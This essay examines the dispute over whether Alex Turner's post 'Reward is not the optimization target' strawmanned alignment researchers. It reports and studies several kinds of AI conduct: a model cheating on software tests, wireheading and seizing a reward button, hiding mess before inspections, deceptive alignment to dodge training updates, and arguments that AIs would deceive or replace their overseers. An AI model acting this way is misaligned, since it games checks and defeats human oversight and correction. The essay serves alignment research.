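# The strawman charge against Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target"

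## What the 2022 post claimed

In July 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner posted an essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI alignment (how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend). Turner argued that a system trained by reinforcement learning need not end up pursuing reward, the number used to score it during training, and that much of the field assumed it would. Several alignment researchers replied that this description of the field was a strawman, because few or no experts held that view. They said researchers already knew that a system scored on one thing in training can end up pursuing another.

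### How reward changes a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat that has to learn to hold a room at 70°F. At each moment the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. The training process then assigns a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps temperatures to heater settings. It starts out close to random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds, the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

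Training produces the policy, which people then use. The training algorithm is a separate procedure that adjusts the policy based on the rewards. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model, the prompt is the situation, and the reply is the action.

Turner's argument rests on what the training algorithm does with the reward. Policy gradient methods, the family that dominates the training of language models, make rewarded actions more probable. The simplest version has one line:

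new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the policy. The gradient gives the direction to move them to make the action just taken more likely, and the learning rate is a small constant that the engineer picks.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B, and has a single parameter, the logit, which sets the probability of A through the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). When the logit is 0, p is 0.5, and the gradient of log p, which equals 1 − p, is also 0.5. If the policy takes A, the learning rate is 0.1 and the reward is 1, the logit rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and p rises to about 0.512. With a reward of 10, the logit would rise by 0.5 and p would rise to about 0.622. A reward of 0 would change nothing, and a negative reward would make A less likely.

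So the reward sets the size and sign of the step. It is not an input to the policy, and it can't be recovered from the step alone. A reward of 10 with a learning rate of 0.01 would have left the logit at 0.05, the same value as a reward of 1 with a learning rate of 0.1.

The methods used in practice are more elaborate but keep this structure. REINFORCE, as Lambert describes it, subtracts a baseline from the reward, often an average of recent rewards, so an action that earns 10 when the average is 10 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a close relative, limits how far a single batch of data can shift the probabilities, but within that limit it behaves much like the simple rule.

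*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (December 2022) restates Turner's point by replacing the familiar picture of a dog that learns to sit for biscuits with one in which a breeder tells a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. The breeder ends up with obedient dogs without ever giving one a biscuit. One reader fairly pointed out that engineers could build a system that takes the reward as an input, though common methods do not. The policy may also pick up the concept of reward elsewhere, such as from text about machine learning. The update rule shows only that a policy can improve under training without representing reward in any form.

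### Two policies with the same score

Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a cleaning robot puts a piece of trash in the bin. One possible policy pursues binned trash, meaning that its choices lead to binned trash across many situations. Another pursues button presses, and bins trash because that gets the button pressed. While the button is out of reach, both policies bin the trash and earn the same reward, so an engineer could not tell from the rewards which one training had produced. If the button comes within reach, the first policy keeps cleaning and the second goes for the button.

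Experiments have produced splits of this general kind. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* recounts one by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun, in which the agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), writing on OpenAI's alignment blog, compare this to a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. Such cases support Turner up to a point, because they show that good scores in training don't determine what a policy aims at. But neither running right nor chasing coins is pursuit of reward, so they are little evidence of how often a policy would aim at reward itself.

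### Turner's two theses

Turner calls a policy a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Because the definition is about choices, a policy can meet it without explicitly representing reward, but scoring well in training is not enough. Of the two robots above, only the one that goes for the button is a reward optimizer.

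Turner makes two separate claims in the essay. The first is that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, will not produce agents that value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. The second is that the reward function is not a statement of how good different outcomes are.

The essay illustrates its claim about trained systems mainly with a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Those might include the thought that the shop is nearby, the expectation of a pleasant evening, or the motor routine for taking out a wallet. None of them is about reward, so strengthening them does not produce a person who lives for reward. If the diner had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and repetition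 could lead towards wireheading. Wireheading means gaining reward by seizing or altering its source instead of doing the task. Turner accepts that this path exists, but he considers it one of many and thinks it is most direct for an agent whose decisions are already about reward.

Turner makes the same point with the trash robot, and proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests something pleasant that any agent would want. Suppose the robot has learned to put trash away and correctly works out that pressing the button would update its cognition. Past training strengthened its trash-related decisions, and Turner sees no reason why those decisions should lead it to press the button. If anything, they should steer it away, because pressing the button would make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to deal with trash. Turner notes a reservation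 from the researcher Quintin Pope in a footnote. Pope expected that such an AI would probably still want to control the button, to stop others from changing its values, but he classed this as power-seeking, not reward-seeking.

Turner disputes the argument that, because training selects for high reward, the systems that survive it should be ones that pursue reward. His counterexample is natural selection, which favoured inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the number of copies of its genes an organism passes on) but did not produce organisms that set out to maximize it. Selection for a quantity therefore does not guarantee pursuit of that quantity. He writes that even if reinforcement learning did turn out to produce reward optimizers, the selection argument alone would be too weak to establish it.

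The post then gives a more concrete argument. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward is equally selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so reward has no special standing among the three. This argument holds while the correlation is perfect, but it weakens when training includes episodes in which a policy can get reward without doing the task, for example because a test misses some errors or a confident wrong answer can fool the grader. In those episodes, a policy that tracks reward gets more of it than one that tracks the task, so the update rule favours the policy that tracks reward. Turner concedes a version of this in the essay. He agrees that an AI that hits the reward button by chance while exploring would become more likely to hit it again, and he recommends keeping the button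 away from the AI until it can foresee the effects.

Turner reads the numbers in a reward function as a reinforcement schedule, a plan for when to strengthen whatever the policy has just done. He names reward shaping as the most prominent practice that already fits this reading. In reward shaping, engineers reward intermediate steps, such as moving towards the bin, that they do not value in themselves. The field usually treats rewards as utilities, numbers that express how good each outcome is. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, describes choosing a reward-maximizing policy as an instance of maximizing expected utility. On the utility reading, the thermostat's designer has declared a room near 70°F to be worth 1 and any other room worth nothing.

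A designer may intend a reward of 1 to express how good an outcome is, but the update will use it as a step size regardless. Turner's thesis is about what the number does in the algorithm. He concluded that alignment researchers should stop looking for an objective that would be safe for an AI to maximize, and instead ask which rewards would build good habits of thought into the system.

### Exceptions and later edits

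The post's title is more categorical than its text. In a section heading, Turner writes that reward "probably" won't be an agent's primary target, and he expects generally intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values around reward, as he thinks some people do. He also names systems that the argument does not cover.

AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent, is the clearest case of an agent whose target is reward. By definition, it weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill its makers and wirehead forever, unless they gave it something like a constant reward. He dismisses the case as irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real system trained by reinforcement learning becomes more like AIXI as it improves.

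Convergence theorems are a harder exception to set aside because they concern learning algorithms. They state conditions under which an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the policy that earns the most reward. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every state of the world and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. If entering a distant state gives a reward of 100 and each step of delay reduces value by a tenth, the state next to it comes to have a value of 100, the one before that 90, the one before that 81, and so on back to the agent's current state. The agent then moves towards the states with higher values. Turner remarks that if people learned this way, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would draw everyone to it, whether or not they had ever tried it. He argues that the theorems do not apply to real agents,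 which cannot try every action in every situation and would soon die if they tried to.

Turner has revised the essay's argument several times. Turner first claimed without qualification that agents which do not think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers, but later wrote only that the most direct route to reward optimization seems to start from decisions already motivated by reward. The original essay also described reward in policy gradient methods as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as not true in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction was needed because the gradient points towards parameter changes that make the action more probable, and these can include linking the action to a feature that was active at the time but played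 no part in the decision. For example, a policy that represented the button while it binned the trash could acquire a link between the two.

According to a note added at the top in September 2023, the post addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting", with PPO and REINFORCE as examples. Model-free methods adjust the policy directly. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. If it also predicts reward, its planning may aim at reward by design. The body of the post is still broader in scope. Turner writes there that he has considered a few model-based setups and thinks the key lessons apply to the general case, though the choice of algorithm might affect what trained agents come to value. He also acknowledges that he had not yet analysed training that starts from a language model that has already read a great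 deal of text, a gap he returned to in 2025.

### What "reward is the target" can mean

Three different claims can hide behind the sentence that reinforcement learning agents maximize reward.

The training claim is that the training algorithm searches for policies that earn high reward. Lambert writes it as an equation where the best policy has the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. This is what the algorithms are for, and Turner does not deny it. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) is a reply that accepts both of his theses in a narrower form, and its title identifies reward as the target of the people who build the systems.

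The definitional claim is that a trained policy pursues reward because that is what reinforcement learning means. This is a mistake, because nothing in the update rule excludes a robot that goes on cleaning beside an unguarded button.

The empirical claim is that capable trained policies will come to pursue reward. This is a forecast, so no definition can settle it, and it could hold for some training methods but not others.

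Whether the strawman charge is fair depends on which of the three claims people actually held. Turner opens by attributing the empirical claim to "many people", who he says expect reward to be the target of "really smart learned policies". He then spends much of the post arguing against the definitional claim, or against the careless inference from the training claim to the empirical one. The sentences he collects from the reinforcement learning literature in an appendix mostly describe an agent whose job is to maximize reward, which could mean any of the three. The researchers who objected in the comments could be right that they had never confused a policy's aim with its training signal, and still expect advanced systems to seek reward. If so, it would be a strawman to attribute the definitional claim to them, but fair to attribute the empirical one.

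## What textbooks and alignment writings said about reward

Turner supported his description of the field with quotations from reinforcement learning texts, and later with passages from well-known writings on AI risk. He found the first quotations among the top Google Scholar results for "reinforcement learning". Such a search mostly returns much-cited introductions to the field, so it is likely to yield many definitions and few forecasts about trained systems.

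### How reinforcement learning texts define the field

*Reward is not the optimization target* opens with a line from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". In a footnote, Turner counts Sutton and Barto among the people who expect trained policies to be reward optimizers, but this line doesn't show that they do. They go on to explain that nobody tells the learner which actions to take, so it must discover by trial which ones yield the most reward. They add that "reinforcement learning" names a problem as well as the methods for solving it. In context, the line describes a problem and supports only the training claim.

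The same book contains a sentence that would have served Turner better. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes a passage in which Sutton and Barto explain that an agent need not ever reach the maximum but is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This seems to be the definitional claim, because it treats trying to increase reward as part of being a reinforcement learning agent. But Sutton and Barto use "agent" for the thing that learns, and a learner that keeps adjusting its policy towards higher reward could fit the sentence even if none of its policies ever aimed at reward. Abel and colleagues quote the passage to argue that the field should study agents that keep improving, instead of agents that find a solution and stop.

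The appendix to Turner's post quotes a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, who write that "the agent's job is to find a policy" that maximizes reinforcement over the long run. Here the agent searches for the policy, so the agent cannot be the policy. This states the training claim clearly and separates the two things that Turner accused the field of conflating. One commenter similarly defended the appendix's quotations as correct, arguing that maximizing reward is the agent's job in the sense that researchers would look for another training algorithm if theirs failed to do it.

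The appendix also quotes a sentence about animals from *Reinforcement learning: The Good, The Bad and The Ugly*, a 2008 review by Dayan and Niv. In conditioning experiments, they write, "animals learn to choose actions to obtain rewards and avoid punishments". This comes closest to the empirical claim, since it describes what trained creatures pursue. But the reward in such an experiment is typically something like food. A rat that presses a lever for food is pursuing the food, not the brain signal that strengthens lever-pressing, which is what Turner's account predicts.

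In 2024 Turner added a sentence from Littman, also from 1996, about the purpose of an agent's actions: "in the problems I consider, their purpose is to maximize reward". The opening words show that Littman is stipulating this for a class of problems, so the sentence also supports the training claim. Turner presented it as one instance of a mantra. He guessed that control theorists in the 1950s had talked about minimizing cost in their own problems, and that reinforcement learning researchers had changed this to maximizing reward. If he is right, the quotations are weaker evidence for his case, because authors who repeat a conventional phrase reveal little about what they expect trained policies to do.

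Part of the difficulty is that the word "agent" is ambiguous. Abel and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, so "the agent" that maximizes something can be the training algorithm, the trained policy or the two together. *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning*, from an online AI textbook, describes the agent as working out what to do given "its goal of maximizing accumulated reward", without specifying which of these the agent is.

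The researcher Steven Byrnes noticed this way of talking before Turner did, writing that "even experts sometimes sloppily talk as if" reinforcement learning agents plan to maximize future reward. Turner replied in the appendix that in many cases it was "incorrect belief" and not just sloppy talk. We can't tell which it was from the quotations alone, because a careless writer and a mistaken one could write the same sentence.

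They are better evidence for Turner's second thesis, which concerns what a reward function expresses. Abel and colleagues describe the reward hypothesis, the principle that designers can express any goal they might have in mind as a reward. The hypothesis leaves open whether a system trained on that reward will come to want what the designer wants.

Abel and colleagues criticize the hypothesis because a single number cannot express every goal. They cite a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues, which gives five conditions that a set of preferences must meet before a standard reward function can capture it. One condition is that the person can rank any two outcomes, so someone who can't compare a walk on the beach with a breakfast fails it. Another excludes some attitudes to risk. Turner, by contrast, objects to using reward to express goals at all. So he had good grounds for saying that practitioners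 usually read rewards as statements of how good outcomes are, but that reading doesn't commit them to the view that trained policies pursue reward.

### The exchange over *Reward is Enough*

*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposed that all the abilities that make up intelligence serve the single goal of maximizing reward. In one of its examples, a squirrel trying to keep hunger down has to recognize good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and bluff other animals about where they are. In another, a robot trying to keep a kitchen clean has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, handle them, and perhaps persuade young children to make less mess. The paper argues that pursuing one goal in a rich enough environment could produce all of these abilities.

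Turner at first treated the paper as proof that reinforcement learning researchers did not understand his point. He argued in the comments that if they had, some would have objected publicly, and he had found nobody who did in 15 minutes of searching. A commenter answered that the paper was compatible with Turner's position, because reward can be enough to drive intelligent behaviour whether or not the resulting policy aims at reward. The commenter compared Turner's complaint to telling evolutionary biologists that they don't understand evolution because they speak of it as optimizing for genetic fitness. Biologists can speak this way even though humans do not set out to maximize their fitness.

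Turner went back to the paper and wrote that he had misunderstood part of it, and that it was "much less egregious" than he had thought. He provisionally retracted his comment and accepted that he had not tried hard enough to read other people's work favourably. But he still disagreed with parts of the paper and thought that Sutton and his co-authors had missed the key points.

The kitchen robot example in "Reward is enough" can be read both ways. "Reward is enough" gives the robot the sole goal "to maximise a reward signal measuring cleanliness", and a footnote suggests that a person could supply the signal by inspecting the kitchen now and then. In the next sentence, the robot is maximizing cleanliness itself. A robot that hid the dirty pans before each inspection would do well on the signal and badly on cleanliness, and the paper does not say which of the two its robot would pursue. It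 treats them as interchangeable, which is evidence that David Silver and his colleagues overlooked Turner's distinction, but does not show that they believed the robot would pursue the signal.

The commenter also suggested asking about the algorithm and the policy separately, instead of talking about what "the RL agent" optimizes, and predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would then tend to give broadly sensible answers. Turner suspected that he and the commenter were using different tests of understanding. His own test was whether people consistently avoid writing sentences that contradict the post. He thought the commenter's might be whether people would accept the point when pressed. A researcher who writes loosely but answers carefully would fail Turner's test and pass the commenter's, so some of the disagreement over how many people "got it" comes from using different tests.

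Turner had written that reward does not "magically" spawn thoughts about reward. The same commenter called this "very strawmanny", because an intelligent policy would know about reward anyway from what it had learned about machine learning and its own situation. Turner agreed that it would, but said he had meant that such thoughts need not become final goals. He changed "magically" to "automatically".

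### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Turner's best-known target among alignment writers is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the early debate about AI risk. In a summary of ways to give an AI values, Bostrom writes that reinforcement learning methods typically involve "creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He says this tends to produce wireheading as the system becomes more intelligent, so reinforcement learning looks unpromising. In 2024 Turner called the passage "nonsense" and wrote that in the most useful modern methods, reward controls the strength of updates to the network. He also complained that Bostrom had dismissed the approach that later gave developers their best tools for alignment, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward.

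In a longer passage in the book, Bostrom explains that the learning algorithm often builds up an evaluation function, which assigns values to situations or actions. His example is a program that learns backgammon by improving its estimates of how good each position is. He says the program is learning which positions help it get reward, not acquiring new final goals. Insofar as such an agent has a final goal at all, "that goal remains constant: to maximize future reward". He concludes that wireheading remains a likely outcome for any reinforcement agent whose model of the world is good enough for the agent to discover it.

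Critics of Turner's 2024 essay answered that he had misread Bostrom. The program Bostrom describes picks its next move by comparing estimates of future reward, so reward enters into its decisions, whereas PPO and REINFORCE use reward only in the update. If Bostrom meant systems of the first type, facts about PPO do not refute him. One commenter noted that PPO dates from 2017, three years after Bostrom's book. Another replied that PPO is a modified version of REINFORCE, published in 1992, and that many other methods also multiply the size of the update by some number. A critic conceded the history but said that in many of those methods the number is an estimate of how an action affects the sum of all future rewards, not the reward itself. The critic took this as a sign that researchers would keep building systems that pursue total reward more consistently.

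The critics are right about which systems Bostrom had in mind, but his conclusion covers more systems than he describes. He starts with what learning algorithms "often" do and ends with "any" reinforcement agent that has a good enough world model. His conclusion is a reasonable forecast from the design of a system that plans by estimating future reward, so in that case it is a version of the empirical claim. In the longer passage he gives no argument that it holds for a system trained by policy gradients, and the short summary, read alone, comes close to the definitional claim.

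Another commenter said the mistake was to treat "optimized for" as if it meant "optimal for". Suppose the trash robot could collect 10,000 units of reward a day by holding down its button. It is trained with the button out of reach, and training raises its daily reward from 5 to 100 by making it better at cleaning. This training has optimized the policy for reward, but has not moved the robot towards the optimal policy, which is to hold down the button. The commenter agreed with Bostrom that wireheading would earn more reward, but argued that training need not produce the best possible policy.

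The commenter did not think the mistake came from ignorance of the update rule, and listed reasons people gave for it around 2017 and 2018. Ideal agents are easier to reason about, and they seemed a better guide to powerful future systems than the weak systems of the day were. Some of the most celebrated programs of the time also had a component that searched for actions with high estimated reward.

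### Systems that plan

AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess program, belongs to that group. Its neural network estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win. Monte Carlo tree search then explores sequences of moves, uses the network to judge the positions it reaches, and selects a move. Turner maintained that reward is not the optimization target even for AlphaZero. He argued that the program relies mostly on the network's learned estimates, which might track something that went along with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree that the program was optimizing for reward if it searched directly on the reward signal, as AIXI does.

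His opponent replied that the network only saves computing time. With enough search, the program would reach the ends of games, where the true reward replaces the estimates and their errors no longer matter. As evidence, the opponent cited how Go and chess programs of this type play. They give up territory or pieces to make victory safer when ahead and take large risks when behind, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

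This is good evidence that such programs do not chase captured pieces. It can't show whether they pursue victory or reward, since in these games a win and the reward for winning always come together, and no legal move alters the score directly. Turner's test for a reward optimizer is whether a system will take reward without doing the task, so the test can't be applied inside a board game.

The disagreement matters because model-based systems may become more important. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a response to a 2025 book chapter by Silver and Sutton, reports that Silver and Sutton expect powerful future AI to have more in common with MuZero than with language models. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game and plans with it. The response makes the same prediction but rejects their view that the alignment problem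 is straightforward.

Even a model-free training method does not guarantee that the trained policy will ignore reward. One critic illustrated this with a choice between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE while the left lever gives reward learns to pull left, and it keeps pulling left if the experimenter stops training and swaps the levers. A second network has memory, sees the rewards it has received, and is trained while the levers are swapped repeatedly. After training, it responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switching, even though its parameters no longer change. It has learned to find the reward and pursue it. But reward is an input in this example, and pulling levers has no other purpose, so the example doesn't show that a cleaning robot would abandon the trash to seek reward.

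### Yudkowsky's list and Cohen's argument

In January 2023 Turner wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky did not seem to "deeply understand" that reward is not the optimization target. He was responding to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI. The charge is hard to accept where trained systems are concerned, because Yudkowsky argued in item 16 that even very hard training on an exact loss function "doesn't thereby create an explicit internal representation of the loss function" that the AI then pursues in new situations. (A loss function plays the same role as reward, except that training lowers it.) His example was that humans do not explicitly pursue genetic fitness, and Turner used the same example in his own post a month after the list appeared. In his reply to item 16, Turner objected to the comparison with evolution and thought that human learning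 within a lifetime was better evidence, but he did not dispute that training can fail to instil its own objective.

Other items do discuss an AI that pursues reward. In item 18, Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI would kill people "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal", because one way to get high reward is to deceive or replace the humans who assign it. He had already said that training does not reliably produce this alignment, so item 18 describes what would happen if it did.

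Turner has a better case against item 19, where Yudkowsky writes that current methods, insofar as they work, work only for aligning an AI on "known direct functions of sense data and reward functions". Turner answered that this treats the methods as designed to make systems pursue reward, when nobody knows how to make a trained system care about its reward either. He also objected to Yudkowsky's complaint that loss functions fail to capture what people want, because he regards a loss function as a tool for shaping a system, not a description of a goal. But he allowed that if Yudkowsky only meant that loss functions won't represent what people want, they probably agree. Most of their remaining disagreement concerns Turner's second thesis.

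*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, defends the empirical claim more explicitly. It argues from six stated assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent, planning over the long term in an unknown environment, would cause everyone to die. Turner, however, later described the paper as a very strong version of the view that policies will maximize reward "because that's the point of RL". Cohen defended the assumptions one by one in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, where he also answered Turner's post. The first assumption is that such an agent will form hypotheses about how its environment works at least as well as a human does. Leaving aside agents whose builders were trying to avoid the assumptions, Cohen put at most a 10% chance on every dangerously advanced agent violating at least one of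 them.

In the essay, Cohen concedes that a chess program could earn superhuman reward just by trying to win. Cohen's argument concerns agents that do well in many unfamiliar settings, such as one that plays a series of new video games with only 50 attempts at each. To score well, the agent must test ideas about what produces reward in each game and act on the best one, which Cohen regards as deliberately optimizing reward. Cohen argues that an agent that found this strategy useful in new games would at least consider it elsewhere and would discover that it works there too. Opponents replied that a person playing such a game starts with expectations about what counts as success and adjusts them to the game. Cohen answered that when reward is the measure of success, this is the same as testing ideas about what produces reward.

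Turner had cited the rarity of wireheading among people as evidence that reinforcement learning does not usually produce reward optimizers. Cohen also rejected this evidence, arguing that people are not pure reinforcement learners because they are born with instincts, such as sexual attraction, that they did not learn from past rewards.

Cohen's inference is weakest where it generalizes from new games to everything else. The player in the example can learn what the game is about only from the score it sees as it plays. A system that can read its instructions could perform well by following them, and might consult its reward only when they were unclear.

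## What researchers said they and their colleagues believed

Many of the people who replied to Turner had already written about how a system's goals can differ from its training signal. They could say what they themselves had understood before July 2022, and both they and Turner made claims about what everyone else understood.

### The charge in the comments

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo described a couple of sentences about reward "magically" spawning thoughts as "very strawmanny", but he did not apply the charge to the whole post. More broadly, he thought Turner had stated the point far too strongly and had overestimated how many people were making the mistake, including in the wider field of reinforcement learning. When Turner wrote that any reasoning derived from the premise of reward optimization was now suspect, Ngo replied that this assumed people had been using the premise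 in the mistaken way. He asked whether the post led to any specific disagreement with Ajeya Cotra, who had recently argued that training powerful AI without specific countermeasures would probably end in an AI takeover.

Turner answered that he had considered going through Cotra's report for disagreements, but had thought it better to offer a new way of thinking than to tell people what they had been doing wrong. He agreed that the post was ambiguous about whether he believed others were mistaken, and said he had held back because people would get defensive. This left him open to the strawman charge, because the post questioned much of alignment thinking without showing any alignment researcher except Turner himself making the mistake.

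Evan Hubinger, lead author on *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), liked the post and was glad Turner had written it, disputing only what it implied about other people. He wrote that his paper had been explicit that nobody knows how to get an agent that actually optimizes for a specified reward function, and that alignment researchers had engaged heavily with the idea since. He thought it extremely clear that "most serious alignment researchers understand the distinction". His co-author Chris van Merwijk wrote that the basic conceptual point was "entirely contained" in their paper, and asked Turner to explain what was different.

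None of the three said that nobody held the view. The closest anyone came was years later, when a commenter on Turner's follow-up essay, *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, felt that "no one actually thinks the AI will care about literal reward", just as no one thinks evolution will make people want to spend their days copying their DNA in test tubes. The commenter immediately backtracked, saying that maybe people do think so and that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had relied on the idea. Another reader replied that it was "pretty plausible that AIs care about the literal reward", and compared this to drug addiction. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on LessWrong, also credits the writer Gwern with arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

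The critics said that most of the relevant people already understood Turner's point and that he had described their position unfairly. The slogan that nobody believed reward was the optimization target therefore overstates their charge.

### Earlier statements of the point

*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses the term "base objective" for the quantity that training scores a system on. Training may produce what the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, a system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and that goal can differ from the base objective. For the trash robot, the base objective would be button presses and the robot's own goal might be binned trash. This covers Turner's first thesis, that the trained policy need not value reward.

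Turner replied that the paper does not cover his second point. It describes reward as an objective, whereas he thinks reward is a means of updating a policy and not an objective of any kind. He also recalled that most of the paper's arguments concerned which policies training selects, and asked who had spelled out what an update does inside the policy. Van Merwijk called the first objection a matter of terminology. On the second, he pointed to the paper's account of deception, in which a policy understands how training works and behaves well so that the updates will not change its real goal. This account holds only if updates strengthen whatever computation produced the rewarded behaviour, including one with a hidden goal.

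This is good evidence that van Merwijk and his co-authors understood the mechanism, but weaker evidence that their readers did, because readers had to infer it from an argument about something else. Van Merwijk did not claim that the paper had communicated the point well.

Another 2019 essay, *Utility ≠ Reward* by Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's co-authors, is more direct. Turner had cited it in a footnote to his post for the observation that reward optimizes a trained agent without the agent necessarily optimizing for reward. He added that his post went further because he denied that reward encodes a goal. After rereading Mikulik's essay, he was "pleasantly surprised" by its treatment and hedges, and raised his estimate of how well at least some people had understood the issue.

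The best match for both of Turner's theses is section 18 of Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), titled "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents". Drexler separates the training mechanism from the agents it produces, and says rewards guide training without being "sources of value for agents". His example is reward shaping, where the rewards that steer an agent towards a goal are distinct from the value of reaching it. When a commenter quoted the section under the post, Turner acknowledged that Drexler had made these points well before him and that he himself had not read the report.

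Drexler's section also supports Turner's account of what people believed. Drexler reports that people who discuss AI safety sometimes assume that a reinforcement learning system is an agent trying to get as much reward as it can, and liken reward to a utility function. He wrote this three years before Turner's post and had no stake in the later quarrel. He doesn't say how common the assumption was beyond "sometimes", but he is a second observer who had seen it. Steven Byrnes made a similar remark about experts' sloppy talk, though he blamed their wording, while Drexler described an assumption.

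Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) also comes close to the second thesis. It calls the objective function the most powerful tool for shaping an AI, and says its power comes from how samples drawn from it shape the agent's motivations and thinking, not from defining those motivations. Turner agreed with the passage but thought it too mild to correct the "enormous mistakes" he saw in other people's work.

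One commenter had argued in December 2019 that a network trained by reinforcement learning need not optimize anything. For example, a network can do well in a maze with keys and chests by following a wall until it sees a key. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had seemed to agree in conversation, but the commenter also remembered many people rejecting this framing. When the commenter gave humans as an example of agents that do not select actions to maximize their reward function, people usually replied that humans roughly are optimizers. Another reply was that AI would be different for some reason. The commenter told this story to show that a few people had the insight by late 2019. It does show that, but it also suggests that the insight was contested.

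The quarrel over strawmen had a precedent in an older LessWrong exchange. Richard Loosemore complained that scenarios of AI catastrophe assumed a reinforcement learner gaming its own reward, a design he thought could never scale up to general intelligence. His opponent answered that the arguments did not depend on the type of system and that such agents were only an illustration. Loosemore said that in his experience people who promoted the scenarios usually fell back on reinforcement learning to justify them.

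### Admissions and concessions

The clearest testimony that people held the mistaken view comes from those who said they had held it themselves. Turner wrote in *Reward is not the optimization target* that "I did my PhD on RL theory, and I still believed it". Richard Ngo argued that the mistake was rarer than Turner thought, but listed "past Richard" among those who had made it. Hubinger agreed that many alignment researchers "used to be making this mistake", so he and Turner disagreed about when most of them had stopped.

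Olli Järviniemi, who later reviewed the post, gave the most detailed account. Järviniemi had first met the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization* and popular versions of it, and could repeat terms such as "base optimizer" without really understanding them. Järviniemi came to understand the idea some months later by reading Turner's post. Järviniemi wrote that readers might say no one makes the mistakes the post describes, "but definitely some people do. I did." The review also said that some people take reward to be the target by definition or by design, a claim that needs an argument.

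Järviniemi later retracted the review, then restored it when Turner asked why. The reasons for the retraction were insecurity about not knowing the details of the algorithms people use, and going along with people who disagreed with Turner on related topics. Järviniemi now called the retraction an overreaction, but regretted not having said more clearly in the review that reward might still turn out to be a target. Järviniemi thought various forms of reward-seeking were very likely, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that cheated on software tests, was already a real example. Järviniemi still admitted the past mistake, but revised the impression the review gave about the empirical claim.

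At least one commenter made the mistake in replying to the post, writing that "by definition" reward must be what reinforcement learning agents optimize for, and that agents which don't do so are not reinforcement learning agents. The commenter then explained that agents do this by changing their behaviour over many trials, which describes the training algorithm. The claim about definition seems to have come from this claim about training, with "agent" meaning both the algorithm and the policy. Turner answered with the policy gradient formula and pointed out that it contains no requirement that the agent optimize for reward. Another commenter, who professed little experience of reinforcement learning, was confused because a model trained by gradient ascent ends up with high reward and "in that sense" does optimize for it, which is correct as a claim about training.

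These two show that the definitional claim was more than Turner's invention. They say little about experts, since anyone can comment on LessWrong.

Turner's critics also made concessions about their colleagues. Ngo agreed that people in reinforcement learning were less aware than they should be that a policy can learn the wrong goal. In a separate discussion of Cotra's report, he wrote that there was good reason to study the reward optimizer hypothesis, because training reinforces policies for getting high reward. But he thought others had focused on it "too much, and not carefully enough". Van Merwijk was still sometimes surprised that people who had read his paper thought certain wireheading scenarios made sense. He had for some time been explaining to them, though seldom on LessWrong, that agents should not generally be expected to wirehead unless training gives them the option.

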